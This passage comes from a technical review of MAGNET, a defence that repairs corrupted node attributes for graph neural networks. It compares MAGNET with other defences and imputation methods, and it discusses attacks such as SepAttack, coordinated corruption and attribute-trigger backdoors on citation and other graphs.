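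The division follows the type of attribute, which is binary in Cora, Citeseer and Coauthor-CS and continuous in PubMed and Wiki-CS. In binary data, every false entry that the mask misses is wrong by a full 1, so smoothing the trusted entries may help reduce these errors. In continuous data, many of the errors that the mask misses are small, so leaving the trusted values alone may be safer. The pattern could be a coincidence, since only two of the datasets are continuous, but it is the best available guide for someone who cannot test both settings.

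Setting p = 0 worked badly with the estimated mask. After injection, its best accuracy was 68.42% on Cora and 56.29% on Citeseer, both lower than with no defence, and 67.74% on PubMed, about the same as with no defence. Without a mask, it could do more harm than most of the other defences. On PubMed under Metattack, p = 0 and q = 2 lowered accuracy from 72.88% to 59.76%. The lack of a convergence guarantee for p = 0 may partly explain these results.

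With the true mask, p = 0 was much more competitive, and under Metattack it gave the best result on all three networks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that p = 0 suits corruption concentrated in a few nodes, as Metattack's edits were. The evidence for this is weak, because the advantage over p = 1 was 0.89 points on Cora but only 0.13 on Citeseer and 0.02 on PubMed.

In 23 of 24 cases, the main table reports the setting of p and q with the highest test accuracy, which suggests that the settings were chosen using the test papers. If they had been chosen using validation papers, a runner-up only 0.02 points behind would sometimes have won. Using the test papers probably made little difference for the estimated mask, because its best setting usually won by a point or more and validation papers would have identified it too.

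MAGNET's consistency depends more on selecting q separately for each dataset than on how q is selected. If p were 1 in every test, its average recovered share on the citation networks would be 51% with q fixed at 2 and 55% with q fixed at 1, both below AirGNN's 62%.

### More corruption

Zhou and colleagues also compared the accuracy of MAGNET, with the best p and q, with that of the undefended GCN at different levels of injected corruption on Cora and Citeseer. MAGNET's lead grew steadily as the corruption increased.

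A defence's lead over the GCN can grow without the repair becoming more effective. A defence that always recovers half of the lost accuracy leads by 5 points when corruption lowers the GCN's accuracy by 10 points, and by 10 points when the loss is 20. The lead can grow even if the recovered share falls. Recovering 40% of a 20-point loss, for example, gives a lead of 8 points, compared with 5 points for recovering 50% of a 10-point loss.

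The plots show that the detector does not suddenly fail within the range tested, which could have happened because the autoencoder trains on the corrupted data. But the plots leave out ElasticGNN and AirGNN, so they do not show whether MAGNET's advantage over its closest competitors also grows.

### Running times

The times below are for the entire program on an A100 graphics processor, with the classifier trained for 200 epochs on Cora and 500 on OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers.

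| | Cora: accuracy | Cora: time | OGB-arxiv: score | OGB-arxiv: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 68.46% | 47.2 s | none | out of memory |
| GNNGuard | 61.96% | 7.4 s | 65.75% | 35.3 min |
| ElasticGNN | 77.74% | 45.2 s | 41.34% | 21.1 min |
| AirGNN | 76.22% | 43.9 s | 52.32% | 11.8 min |
| MAGNET, estimated mask | 79.07% | 45.7 s | 68.68% | 36.3 min |
| MAGNET, true mask | 78.48% | 33.6 s | 69.57% | 30.9 min |

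On Cora, MAGNET took about as long as ElasticGNN and AirGNN, even though it also trained an autoencoder. On OGB-arxiv, it took three times as long as AirGNN but scored 16 points higher. The comparison omits the undefended GCN, which scored 68.42% on that dataset, only 0.26 points below MAGNET. ElasticGNN and AirGNN were much less accurate there than the undefended GCN.

These times are for a single run, and tuning requires several. Changing the learning rate means rerunning only the classifier, but changing ν₀, p or q means repeating the repair as well. Trying all three values of ν₀ with all four pairs of p and q therefore takes twelve repairs. The autoencoder's predictions do not depend on any of these settings, so the same mask can be used for all of them.

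### The five other graphs

On the remaining graphs, Zhou and colleagues reported injection only. The table compares MAGNET with whichever of the four defences did best on each.

| | GCN, clean | GCN, corrupted | Best other defence | MAGNET, no mask | MAGNET, estimated mask | MAGNET, true mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 90.19 | 82.41 | 80.67 (GNNGuard) | 84.04 | 86.50 | 89.23 |
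| Wiki-CS | 77.62 | 65.44 | 71.36 (AirGNN) | 70.83 | 72.40 | 75.50 |
| OGB-arxiv | 71.10 | 68.42 | 65.75 (GNNGuard) | 68.24 | 68.68 | 69.57 |
| Wisconsin | 56.47 | 48.24 | 61.76 (APPNP) | 55.49 | 64.31 | 65.69 |
| Texas | 65.14 | 58.92 | 59.77 (ElasticGNN) | 60.27 | 60.81 | 60.54 |

The evidence for repairing entries is clearest on Coauthor-CS, where all four other defences did worse than no defence, while MAGNET recovered 53% of the lost accuracy with the estimated mask and 88% with the true one. Liu and colleagues had found AirGNN especially sensitive to λ on this graph, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. For OGB-arxiv, the description of the experiments gives the measure as AUROC (the area under a curve of true against false positives) instead of accuracy, so the small loss on that graph is hard to compare with the others.

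On the Wisconsin graph, MAGNET was more accurate with corrupted attributes than the GCN was with clean ones, a recovered share of about 195%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of the method's potential on heterophilic graphs. But APPNP and AirGNN also beat the clean GCN there, with 61.76% and 61.56%, and APPNP cannot identify false attributes. More likely, a plain GCN is a poor classifier for this graph, so almost any change to its message passing or input helps.

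The Texas results are too close to rank. MAGNET's lead of 1.89 points over the undefended GCN amounts to less than one page in a test set of about 37, and the standard deviation between runs was 2.18 points.

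## Corruptions that reconstruction error may miss

The errors in MAGNET's main tests suit its detector because they are few, differ from the surrounding values, and were generated without regard to the autoencoder. Real corruption may have none of these properties.

### A change spread over every node

In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Farid Mafi and colleagues worked out which attribute change disturbs a GCN most when its total size is limited. They ignored the nonlinear function σ, so the class scores change by Â^L ΔX W, where W is again the product of the learned weight matrices. They then maximised the largest singular value of that matrix, a measure of its size, while the squares of all the entries of ΔX could add up to at most b². One optimal change is

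ΔXᵢⱼ = b · √(d̃ᵢ / Σₖ d̃ₖ) · wⱼ.

The vector w is a unit vector with one entry per feature, and it is the combination of features to which W responds most strongly. The "separation" in the title refers to the graph alone setting how much each node changes and the weights alone setting which features change. Every node changes in proportion to the square root of its degree, counting the self-edge, so a paper with 15 neighbours changes twice as much as a paper with three.

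The proof splits ΔX into patterns that Â scales by fixed factors. In the three-paper chain, those factors are 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so after two layers the smoothest pattern keeps its full strength, the intermediate one keeps a quarter, and the most abrupt one keeps 1/36. Any part of the budget used on the last two patterns therefore has less effect. In a connected graph, the pattern with factor 1 is always √d̃ᵢ, which is (1.41, 1.73, 1.41) in the chain and stays the same after any number of message-passing layers.

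Mafi and colleagues call the resulting attack SepAttack. Under the formula, every paper's class scores move in the same direction, and a large enough budget would push nearly all papers into one class.

### The lowest graph frequency

When the Laplacian includes self-edges, the pattern √d̃ᵢ has zero smoothness energy, so it is the lowest graph frequency. MAGNET penalises only the detail coefficients, which come mainly from higher frequencies, so it should barely respond to SepAttack. This is an inference from the two papers' formulas; neither paper tested the attack against MAGNET.

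The match is approximate because MAGNET's Laplacian leaves out self-edges, so its smoothest pattern is √dᵢ instead of √d̃ᵢ. The two differ most at nodes with few neighbours. √(d + 1) is 1.41 times √d for a node with one neighbour, but only 1.12 times for a node with four. In the chain, the detail part contains about 0.4% of the squared size of the SepAttack pattern, compared with 29% for a false word in one outer paper.

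The mask is unlikely to help either. The largest budget in the experiments, 10, typically changes each of Cora's 3.9 million entries by 0.005, a twentieth of MAGNET's threshold. Changes to the most influential words are larger, but an autoencoder trained on the altered matrix can learn to add nearly the same shift to every paper's reconstruction. The mask would then mark most of the altered entries as trusted.

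### Damage and limits of SepAttack

With the same budget of 10, the attack reduced accuracy severely in one set of experiments and moderately in another. The table gives the accuracy of a two-layer GCN in per cent.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split, clean | 82.7 | 69.9 | 78.1 |
| Standard split, SepAttack | 16.0 | 15.4 | 40.6 |
| 10% of nodes for training, clean | 82.6 | 74.6 | 86.1 |
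| 10% of nodes for training, SepAttack | 65.4 | 62.1 | 42.4 |

On the standard split, accuracy on Cora and Citeseer is close to chance. Mafi and colleagues do not explain why the same attack budget reduced accuracy much less on the other split. The additional training labels may have helped, or the attributes may have been scaled differently. Cora's matrix of zeros and ones has a size of about 221 in the norm that limits the attack. If one experiment first divided each row by its sum, the size would be only about 12, and a change of size 10 would be nearly as large as the data.

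A change does more damage when it is spread smoothly across the nodes. On PubMed, allocating the change by degree lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 42.4%, while a change with the same size and feature direction w, but with random amounts and signs across the nodes, lowered it to 75.0%. Unlike smooth changes, random ones partly cancel when the network mixes neighbours' features. The exact proportions matter less, because an equal change at every node did only 3 to 10 points less damage than SepAttack at this budget.

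SepAttack is optimal only for the simplified network. On the real nonlinear GCN, a 40-step gradient attack of the same size did more harm on all four citation networks tested, including a drop of 64.1 points on PubMed, compared with 43.7 for SepAttack. SepAttack also needs the weights of a trained GCN. This is a mild restriction on data with continuous attributes, where changes computed from one GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other types of network. On Cora and Citeseer, the range was 21% to 69% according to the paper's text, but 20% to 73% in its table.

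Cora's binary attributes also make the smooth attack harder. The figures in the table come from fractional changes, which a check for values other than 0 and 1 would expose. A budget of 10 corresponds to 100 flips between 0 and 1, which can reach fewer than 4% of Cora's papers. Choosing the flips by the same formula concentrates them on well-connected papers and influential words, and each flip is still an abrupt change of 1. The smooth attack is therefore a more realistic threat to word weights or sensor readings than to lists of words.

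Flips can still be effective against single papers. For these attacks, Mafi and colleagues replaced the degree pattern with each node's influence on the target. Five flips in a Cora paper changed the prediction for 23.0% of targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack. When the attacker could edit only the target's neighbours, five flips changed the prediction for 19.0% of targets.

The risk also depends on when the classifier is trained. SepAttack uses the weights of an already trained classifier, whereas MAGNET trains its classifier after the repair. A classifier trained on the shifted attributes could learn to offset much of the shift. The risk is greater when someone repairs new data and passes them to an existing classifier.

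Zhou and colleagues assume that the local corruptions E₂ are sparse and that the global noise E₁ averages out to zero. A shift of every node in the same direction is neither sparse nor zero on average, so their equation has no term for it. SepAttack therefore does not refute their claim. But a user who has only X cannot check whether its errors are sparse, and a mask with few flags could result from either clean or smoothly corrupted data.

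### Neighbours with the same false value

Coordinated corruption, such as a false attribute shared by a cluster of fake accounts, can escape detection even when it is sparse. Zhou and colleagues assume that a corrupted node's attributes differ from those of its neighbours in the same community, which fails when those neighbours share the same false attribute.

Suppose 20 fake accounts all link to one another, and each also links to one genuine account that has three genuine neighbours. Two rounds of message passing again stand in for the autoencoder, with a threshold of 0.1.

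| Entry | Observed value | Prediction | Error | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake account, false value at all 20 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Genuine account linked to one of them | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Fake account, false value at this one only | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

The mask marks all 20 false entries as reliable and flags the correct one next to them. A trained autoencoder may do no better, because it is more likely to encode a false value that recurs in 20 similar accounts than one that appears only once.

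The repair then makes the data worse, because it uses trusted entries to estimate flagged ones, and the false value pulls the genuine account's entry upwards. A larger smoothness penalty would not correct the fake accounts, because their values already agree.

Coordination is much harder in a sparse network without tight groups. In the four-neighbour graph with no short loops, an attacker who altered all 53 papers within three steps of a chosen paper would hide the false entry at only five of them, the chosen paper and its direct neighbours. The rest are too close to papers with correct values. Tightly linked groups are therefore the main concern, and attribute injection rarely selects such a group because it chooses nodes at random.

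### Triggers hidden in attributes

A backdoor attack may leave overall accuracy unchanged. The attacker adds a distinctive pattern, called a trigger, to a few training nodes and labels them all with one target class. A classifier trained on these nodes learns to assign other nodes with the trigger to that class. Most graph backdoors attach small groups of new nodes as triggers. SPEAR, a 2025 attack, instead changes only the attributes of existing nodes, modifying about 2% of the features.

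Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, tested whether reconstruction error can find such nodes. Their method, CoGBD, resembles the detector in MAGNET, with a two-layer GCN as encoder and a feed-forward decoder for the attributes. A second decoder predicts the combined attributes of each node's neighbours. If xᵢ is a node's attribute row, mᵢ is the combined row of its neighbours, and a hat marks a decoder's output, the error is

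eᵢ = ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + α‖mᵢ − m̂ᵢ‖² + β‖xᵢ − m̂ᵢ‖².

The numbers α and β weight the two terms that involve the neighbours. CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. It trains the classifier to be less confident in the given labels of suspicious training nodes, instead of repairing their attributes.

The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test nodes that the classifier assigns to the target class. The results against SPEAR were as follows.

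| | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training nodes | 40 | 160 | 160 | 565 |
| Attack success, plain GCN | 97.27% | 92.84% | 100% | 96.56% |
| Attack success, GNNGuard | 52.55% | 70.12% | 44.86% | 97.51% |
| Attack success, CoGBD | 0% | 7.27% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned nodes that CoGBD found | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The plain GCN classified clean test papers in Cora with 84.07% accuracy despite the backdoor, so the usual accuracy test would not have exposed the attack, but reconstruction error did. Detection weakened in a larger attack on OGB-arxiv, where CoGBD found 76.59% of the 1,017 poisoned nodes, although the attack still succeeded only 3.90% of the time.

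These are good results for per-node scores, but they do not show that MAGNET could repair a trigger. CoGBD does not identify which of a Cora paper's 1,433 entries are false, and a repair would have to find the roughly 29 that SPEAR changed. CoGBD also flags three per cent of Cora's training graph, or about 65 papers, so at least 25 must be false alarms when only 40 are poisoned. It can tolerate false alarms because it only adjusts the training, but a repair would overwrite correct words in those papers. Even a perfect repair of X would leave the 40 poisoned papers with the attacker's labels.

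It is also unclear how much of the defense's success comes from reconstructing a node's own attributes, the only part that MAGNET shares. Pan and colleagues removed each of the three error terms in turn on OGB-arxiv, and SPEAR's success rate stayed below 1%, but they did not test the first term alone. A separate baseline used DOMINANT, the autoencoder that scores whole nodes, and removed the edges of the nodes it flagged. SPEAR still succeeded 99.41% of the time on Cora. DOMINANT may still have flagged the poisoned nodes, since cutting a node's edges leaves a trigger in its attributes intact.

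Pan and colleagues say CoGBD detects poisoned nodes because they do not match their neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average cosine similarity between a node and its neighbourhood was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for poisoned ones. On Flickr the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, yet CoGBD found every poisoned node. It must have detected those nodes by some other feature, perhaps unusually large values, as with the long papers that attribute injection favours.

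They also offer a proof that every effective backdoor lowers this similarity on average. For attribute triggers, the proof assumes that the neighbours' average stays the same and that the attacker does not try to match it. Coordinated corruption breaks the first assumption. If a node and all its neighbours receive the same trigger t, and similarity is the inner product of the node's row and the neighbours' average, the change in similarity includes the positive term ‖t‖². A strong enough shared trigger could make the poisoned nodes look more typical than clean ones. SPEAR does not coordinate its triggers, so the experiments do not test that case.

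### Attackers who know the defence

The proof's second assumption, that an attacker won't adapt to the detector, has held up poorly in research on edge attacks. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven defences, including GNNGuard, to represent the main categories among 49 published ones. They chose them before running any experiments, so they could not have used the results to pick the weakest. Their attacks are adaptive, meaning they are tailored using full knowledge of the model, its data and its defensive steps.

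They compared these adaptive attacks with the usual procedure, in which the attacker designs changes against a plain GCN and then applies them to the defence. Robustness, measured by summarising accuracy over a range of attack sizes, was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks, and almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. The first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another.

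SVD-GCN is the closest parallel to MAGNET. It replaces the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from the matrix's main components, which filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds. To attack this defence, Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how well each possible edge fits the main components of the clean matrix and favoured edges that fit well. The filter kept those edges, and accuracy fell sharply. A smooth attribute change could pass through MAGNET's repair for a similar reason, because the repair does not penalise the smooth part of the signal.

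The sharp threshold in MAGNET's mask gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change to an entry usually leaves its flag unchanged. To adapt, the attacker could replace the threshold with a gradual one during the search, compute gradients through the autoencoder and the 15 repair iterations, and penalise any reconstruction error above 0.1. The attacker would then test the result against the original mask. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend the same approach for defences that filter edges.

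For continuous attributes, a crude version of the attack needs no gradients through the defence. If the autoencoder predicted a PubMed paper's original weights exactly and the attacker raised all 500 by 0.09, every error would stay below the threshold. The row would still have moved a Euclidean distance of 2.0, compared with about 1.3 if one word had gone from absent to the maximum weight.

Zhou and colleagues did not test MAGNET against an adaptive attack, arguing that they did not need one to compare how well methods recover from the same corrupted input. That is reasonable for accidental errors, which do not adapt to a defence. But a deliberate attacker can adapt, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well MAGNET would withstand one. Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same weakness in the tests of edge defences.

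The 40% figure does not apply to attacks on attributes. The main experiments by Mujkanovic and colleagues changed only edges, and just one of the seven defences they examined came from a paper that discussed changes to attributes. An attacker who edits attributes also faces different limits, such as having to keep a paper or profile believable. The study is a good reason to distrust a defence that nobody has tested with an attack designed against it, but it does not estimate how much accuracy MAGNET would lose.

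### Networks in which neighbours normally differ

In a heterophilic graph, the detector can fail even on uncorrupted data, because a correct value often differs from neighbouring values. Such a difference is stronger evidence of corruption when links more often join nodes of the same class.

Suppose a word occurs in 80% of pages on one topic and in 5% of pages on any other topic. A page contains the word, but none of its four neighbours do. Either the page is about that topic and the word is genuine, or the page is about something else and the word is false. The table compares these two explanations using the shares of same-class links in Cora and Texas. The comparison assumes that neighbours are independent and that links to other classes are spread evenly among those classes.

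| | Cora | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Links within the same class | 81% | 11% |
| Number of classes | 7 | 5 |
| Chance that all four neighbours lack the word, if it is genuine | 1.4% | 57% |
| Chance that all four neighbours lack the word, if it is false | 74% | 38% |

With Cora's links, disagreement with the neighbours is about 53 times as likely if the word is false as if it is genuine, so it is strong evidence of corruption. With Texas's links, disagreement is more likely if the word is genuine, so a detector that flags it would do worse than one that ignored the neighbours.

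The repair adapts to heterophilic graphs even less than the autoencoder does, because its penalty favours similar values at linked nodes in every graph. If lecturers' pages link mainly to students' pages, the repair fills a flagged entry on a lecturer's page with a value typical of students, even when the mask is perfect. Zhou and colleagues leave heterophilic graphs to future work. MAGNET scored high on Wisconsin, but APPNP also did well there, so the result is not enough to show that MAGNET handles heterophilic graphs.

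Smooth corruption is no easier to find in these graphs, because SepAttack's pattern depends on how many links each node has, not on whether those links join similar nodes. Mafi and colleagues tested it on three university networks, Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell. On Wisconsin it raised a GCN's error rate from 47.1% to 73.7%, compared with 65.9% for the 40-step gradient attack. They report that the propagation matrix for these graphs has a largest eigenvalue above 2, but for the symmetric matrix in their theorem that value is always 1. The experiments may have kept the direction of the links between pages, in which case the theorem does not strictly cover them.

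## Other ways to fill in or withstand corrupted features

MAGNET corrects the attributes before it trains a classifier. Imputation also works before training, but calculates the new values differently. Test-time methods keep a trained classifier as it is and change the graph it receives. Robust training changes the classifier so that false attributes affect its predictions less. Of these alternatives, only imputation needs to know which entries are wrong.

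### Treating flagged entries as missing

Once the mask has flagged an entry, a user can treat that entry as missing and draw on the large body of work on incomplete graphs, such as social networks in which some members never state their age.

Leaving missing features unfilled can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Graph Hopfield Networks*, Rao, Wa and Athavale (2026) tested this on Amazon Photo, a network of products that people buy together. Hiding half of the features lowered a GCN's accuracy from 89.7% to 81.2% and APPNP's from 92.2% to 65.0%. Adding noise to the features instead lowered APPNP's accuracy by only 0.4 points and did not lower the GCN's. Their own model learns a set of typical patterns during training and retrieves the ones that best match each node. It reached 91.9% on the incomplete data with this memory of patterns and 86.9% without it.

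### Feature propagation

A simpler remedy is to fill each gap from the neighbouring nodes. Rossi, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Feature Propagation in Learning on Graphs*, do this in four steps:

1. Set every missing entry to 0.
2. Multiply X by D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which is one round of message passing without self-edges.
3. Reset the known entries to their observed values.
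4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Forty rounds were enough in their experiments.

Suppose three papers all cite one another. Paper 1 contains a certain word, and the entries for that word at papers 2 and 3 are missing. Each paper has two neighbours, so step 2 replaces its value with the plain average of the other two. The table gives the values at papers 1, 2 and 3, with and without the reset.

| Round | With the reset | Without the reset |
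|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.38 |
| Limit | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The reset holds paper 1's known value at 1, so the value doesn't fade as it spreads, and the missing entries eventually match it. If paper 2's entry were known to be 0, paper 3 would receive 0.5 in the first round and stay at that value.

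Rossi and colleagues proved that, on any connected graph, the rounds converge to the values that minimise the smoothness energy while leaving the known entries unchanged. The starting values in the gaps don't affect the result. Like MAGNET's repair, feature propagation can fill a binary entry with a value such as 1.41, because the weights depend on the number of neighbours.

The method handles each feature separately, so it can take MAGNET's mask directly. One round is then

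X ← M ⊙ X_obs + (1 − M) ⊙ (D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) X),

where X_obs is the observed matrix. Unlike MAGNET with q = 2, this formula never adjusts a trusted entry. A false word that the mask has missed therefore becomes a permanent source of error. In the triangle, if paper 1's word is false but trusted, the other two papers acquire it at full strength.

When 99% of the features were missing, accuracy with feature propagation fell by about 4% in relative terms, averaged over the benchmarks, or about three points for a classifier with 80% accuracy. GCNMF and PaGNN, two GNNs that handle missing attributes internally, lost 53.33% and 21.25%. Feature propagation takes about ten seconds on a graph with 2.5 million nodes and 123 million edges.

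Gaps that a detector creates differ from random gaps, so this doesn't show that a mask with many false alarms does little harm. Keeping a random 1% of Cora's entries would preserve about 490 of its 49,000 1s. A detector that flagged every 1 would leave only 0s, and feature propagation would then fill every gap with 0.

The filled-in values are also very smooth. Rossi and colleagues found that on Cora, the reconstruction lost more high-frequency content as more entries were missing. They consider this acceptable because GNNs rely mainly on low frequencies. The method suits classification, but it cannot recover a word that occurs in one paper and in none of its neighbours.

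### MIGDiff: several guesses for each gap

Feature propagation gives one answer for each missing entry, although many different sets of words could be plausible for the same paper. Liu, Chen and Cai (2026), in *MIGDiff*, produce several answers with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. MIGDiff is for nodes that have no attributes at all. It works as follows:

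1. One encoder computes a code for every node from the links alone. Another computes a code from the words of each node that has them. A shared decoder learns to turn either code back into words.
2. During training, the program adds noise to the link-based codes of the nodes without attributes. A second network learns to recover the original codes, using the edges and the codes of nodes with known attributes.
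3. To fill the gaps, this network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, and the decoder converts the result into attributes.
4. The program repeats the third step three times and averages the results.

In the main tests, 40% of nodes had attributes. A GCN given the imputed attributes classified 85.81% of the test papers correctly on Cora and 69.90% on Citeseer. The runner-up, AmGCL, reached 85.29% and 69.75%. The more elaborate model therefore gained little on these two networks over a method whose first step, like feature propagation, minimises the smoothness energy. Its lead was larger on a network of computer products, where it reached 89.80% and the next best method reached 87.95%. The comparison does not include feature propagation itself.

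MIGDiff recovered a paper's topic much better than its text. On Cora, its ten highest-scoring words included 17.65% of the words actually in a paper, and its top 50 included 37.71%. For a paper with 18 words, that is about three correct guesses out of ten and seven out of 50. The competing methods did slightly worse.

Averaging over three samples also hides a problem of scale. Liu, Chen and Cai reported an average variance between samples of 2.70 per attribute on Cora. Three numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above one third, so many of MIGDiff's outputs must lie well outside the 0 to 1 range of Cora's data. Users can still rank words by plausibility with these outputs, but would have to rescale them before writing them into X.

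Replacing whole rows suits some corruptions better than others. Discarding the copied row after attribute injection loses almost nothing, but if a paper has one false word and 17 genuine ones, MIGDiff would discard all 18. Liu, Chen and Cai tested only missing attributes, and none of the remaining attributes were false.

### GTrans: changing the graph at test time

Corrupted data may arrive only after a classifier has been trained. *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced GTrans for this situation. GTrans keeps the classifier's weights fixed and looks for a matrix ΔX to add to the attributes, so the classifier receives X + ΔX. It can also delete a limited number of edges. It has no mask and does not limit the number of nonzero entries in ΔX or their size.

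Gradient descent chooses ΔX, but it needs something to minimise, and the test labels are unknown. GTrans uses a substitute that compares three versions of each node's representation: zᵢ from the current graph, ẑᵢ after randomly deleting some edges, and z̃ᵢ after shuffling the attributes among the nodes. The loss is

Σ [cos(z̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − cos(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)],

where cos is cosine similarity. Minimising it favours attributes that give a node a similar representation when a few links disappear and a different one when the attributes belong to someone else. For corrupted attributes, Jin and colleagues also included the classification error on the training nodes.

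They proved that a small enough step along this substitute's gradient reduces the true test error whenever the two gradients are positively correlated. Checking this condition requires the test labels, so in practice it remains an assumption.

In a repeat of the Gaussian replacement test from the AirGNN experiments, which tests false attributes, GTrans raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 44.29% to 67.36% with 30% of nodes noisy. The GTrans paper elsewhere gives the improvement as 31.0%, which matches neither the 23-point difference nor the relative increase of 52%.

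Other classifiers also did better on the graph after GTrans had adapted it to a GCN. APPNP's accuracy rose from 48.26% to 70.65%, and AirGNN's from 58.51% to 70.84%. The benefit of changing X therefore extends beyond the network used to choose the changes. Jin and colleagues also used the same loss to adjust the weights instead of the data. Under attribute noise, adjusting the data worked better on three of four datasets. One reason is that false attributes can leave two nodes from different classes with identical inputs to the later layers after message passing. No choice of weights in those layers can then separate the nodes, but changing the attributes can.

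However, GTrans selects the values in X + ΔX to make the classifier's representations more consistent rather than to restore the original record, so they need not resemble the words that the paper originally contained.

### Learned offsets for a pre-trained network

Adversarial graph prompting also adds numbers to a node's attributes, but it learns how to compute them before the corrupted data arrive. A prompt here is a vector that a small trainable module adds to a node's representation while the large pre-trained network stays fixed. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, place one such module before each layer. It computes

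P = BatchNorm(σ(X W_d) W_u),

where W_d compresses each node's 300 numbers to 64, W_u expands them to 300 again, and BatchNorm rescales the result. The layer then receives X + P.

Training alternates between an attack, which searches for the changes to attributes and edges that most increase the error, and an update to the modules that reduces the error under those changes. This happens during fine-tuning, so the modules can be applied to new data without further training.

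Zhang and colleagues prove that suitable prompts can cancel any noise. If the noise in the attributes is E_x, the prompt P = −E_x restores the clean input, because (X + E_x) − E_x = X. But this shows only that such a prompt exists. To compute it, the module would have to separate the noise from the signal, which is as hard as finding the false entries. Exact cancellation is also usually impossible because a module that passes everything through 64 numbers cannot produce every possible pattern of 300 numbers.

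The experimental gains are still large. Zhang and colleagues tested prompting on seven molecular datasets, where the task is to predict properties such as toxicity. On the HIV dataset under an attack on the attributes, prompting achieved an AUC of 75.60%, compared with 66.88% for retraining the whole network. When the attack also changed edges, prompting averaged 68.93% across all seven datasets, about ten points above the next best method. Prompting trained only 2.6% as many parameters as full retraining.

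The attack in these tests was the same type used in training and could change any one number by at most 0.8. The graphs were all molecules of about 20 to 35 atoms, not citation networks.

### ACGMAE: hiding attributes to learn from them

A masked autoencoder hides part of its input and learns to reconstruct the hidden part. GraphMAE, a standard version for graphs, replaces the attribute rows of randomly chosen nodes with a learned placeholder. ACGMAE, by Shen and colleagues, adds a harder task by choosing individual attribute entries to hide.

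ACGMAE uses the gradient of the reconstruction error to choose which attribute entries to mask. If the gradient for an entry is strongly negative, lowering that entry raises the error, so the entry is useful for reconstruction. ACGMAE sets the entries with the most negative gradients to 0 and trains the network to rebuild the attributes without them, so the network learns not to depend on a few particular words.

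Shen and colleagues write this step as M ⊙ X, the same notation that MAGNET uses, but the two masks have different meanings:

| | ACGMAE's mask | MAGNET's mask |
|---|---|---|
| What a 0 marks | An entry that helps reconstruction | An entry that looks false |
| What the program does with it | Hides it temporarily | Replaces it permanently |
| When the mask applies | During training, with new choices as the network changes | After the autoencoder's training |

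ACGMAE's mask does not locate corruption. The network learns to reproduce the corrupted feature matrix because no clean version is available. Hiding 1s also simulates deleted words better than it simulates falsely added words.

The model's other two components rebuild the edges and apply contrastive learning. The contrastive component trains the network to give each paper similar representations in the attacked graph and in a second graph that links papers with similar attributes. It also makes the representations of linked papers more similar, but less so when the papers seem to belong to different groups, which limits the influence of false edges.

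The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Noise" is Gaussian noise on the attributes at the 50% setting, and "combined" adds a Metattack that changes 25% of the edges. The best competitor is the most accurate of the eight other methods.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean | 82.19 | 72.71 | 86.31 |
| ACGMAE, clean | 84.97 | 74.97 | 85.39 |
| GCN, noise | 62.57 | 66.40 | 68.49 |
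| GraphMAE, noise | 71.73 | 61.14 | 71.29 |
| Best competitor, noise | 75.79 (STABLE) | 69.52 (STABLE) | 79.08 (ARIEL) |
| ACGMAE, noise | 81.01 | 71.46 | 80.05 |
| GCN, combined | 58.10 | 60.13 | 62.57 |
| GraphMAE, combined | 65.74 | 59.89 | 62.23 |
| Best competitor, combined | 65.74 (GraphMAE) | 69.39 (SP-AGCL) | 62.87 (ARIEL) |
| ACGMAE, combined | 74.55 | 72.61 | 65.74 |

On Cora, noise lowered ACGMAE's score by about four points and the GCN's by nearly 20. On PubMed, ACGMAE scored less than a point higher than ARIEL under noise, and the combined attack lowered ACGMAE's score by almost 20 points. STABLE, ARIEL and SP-AGCL defend against false edges, so ACGMAE was compared with few methods designed for this kind of noise.

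The gradient-guided mask accounted for less than half of the improvement. Shen and colleagues added the components one at a time. On noisy Cora, the mask raised accuracy from 71.73% to 72.54%, rebuilding the edges raised it to 74.51%, and contrastive learning raised it to 81.01%. The mask helped more on Citeseer, adding three points under noise and nearly seven under the combined attack. Because they always added the components in the same order, these figures do not show what contrastive learning would achieve without the mask.

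### SepAT: training against a smooth shift

SepAttack, the smooth shift of every node's attributes that MAGNET's repair would hardly notice, also suggests a defence. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi and colleagues call it SepAT. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the most harmful change at every training step, which is slow. SepAT calculates the change from the SepAttack formula instead, using the current weights, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

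(α/|V_L|) Σ_u Σ_± ‖f(X ± ΔX)_u − f(X)_u‖².

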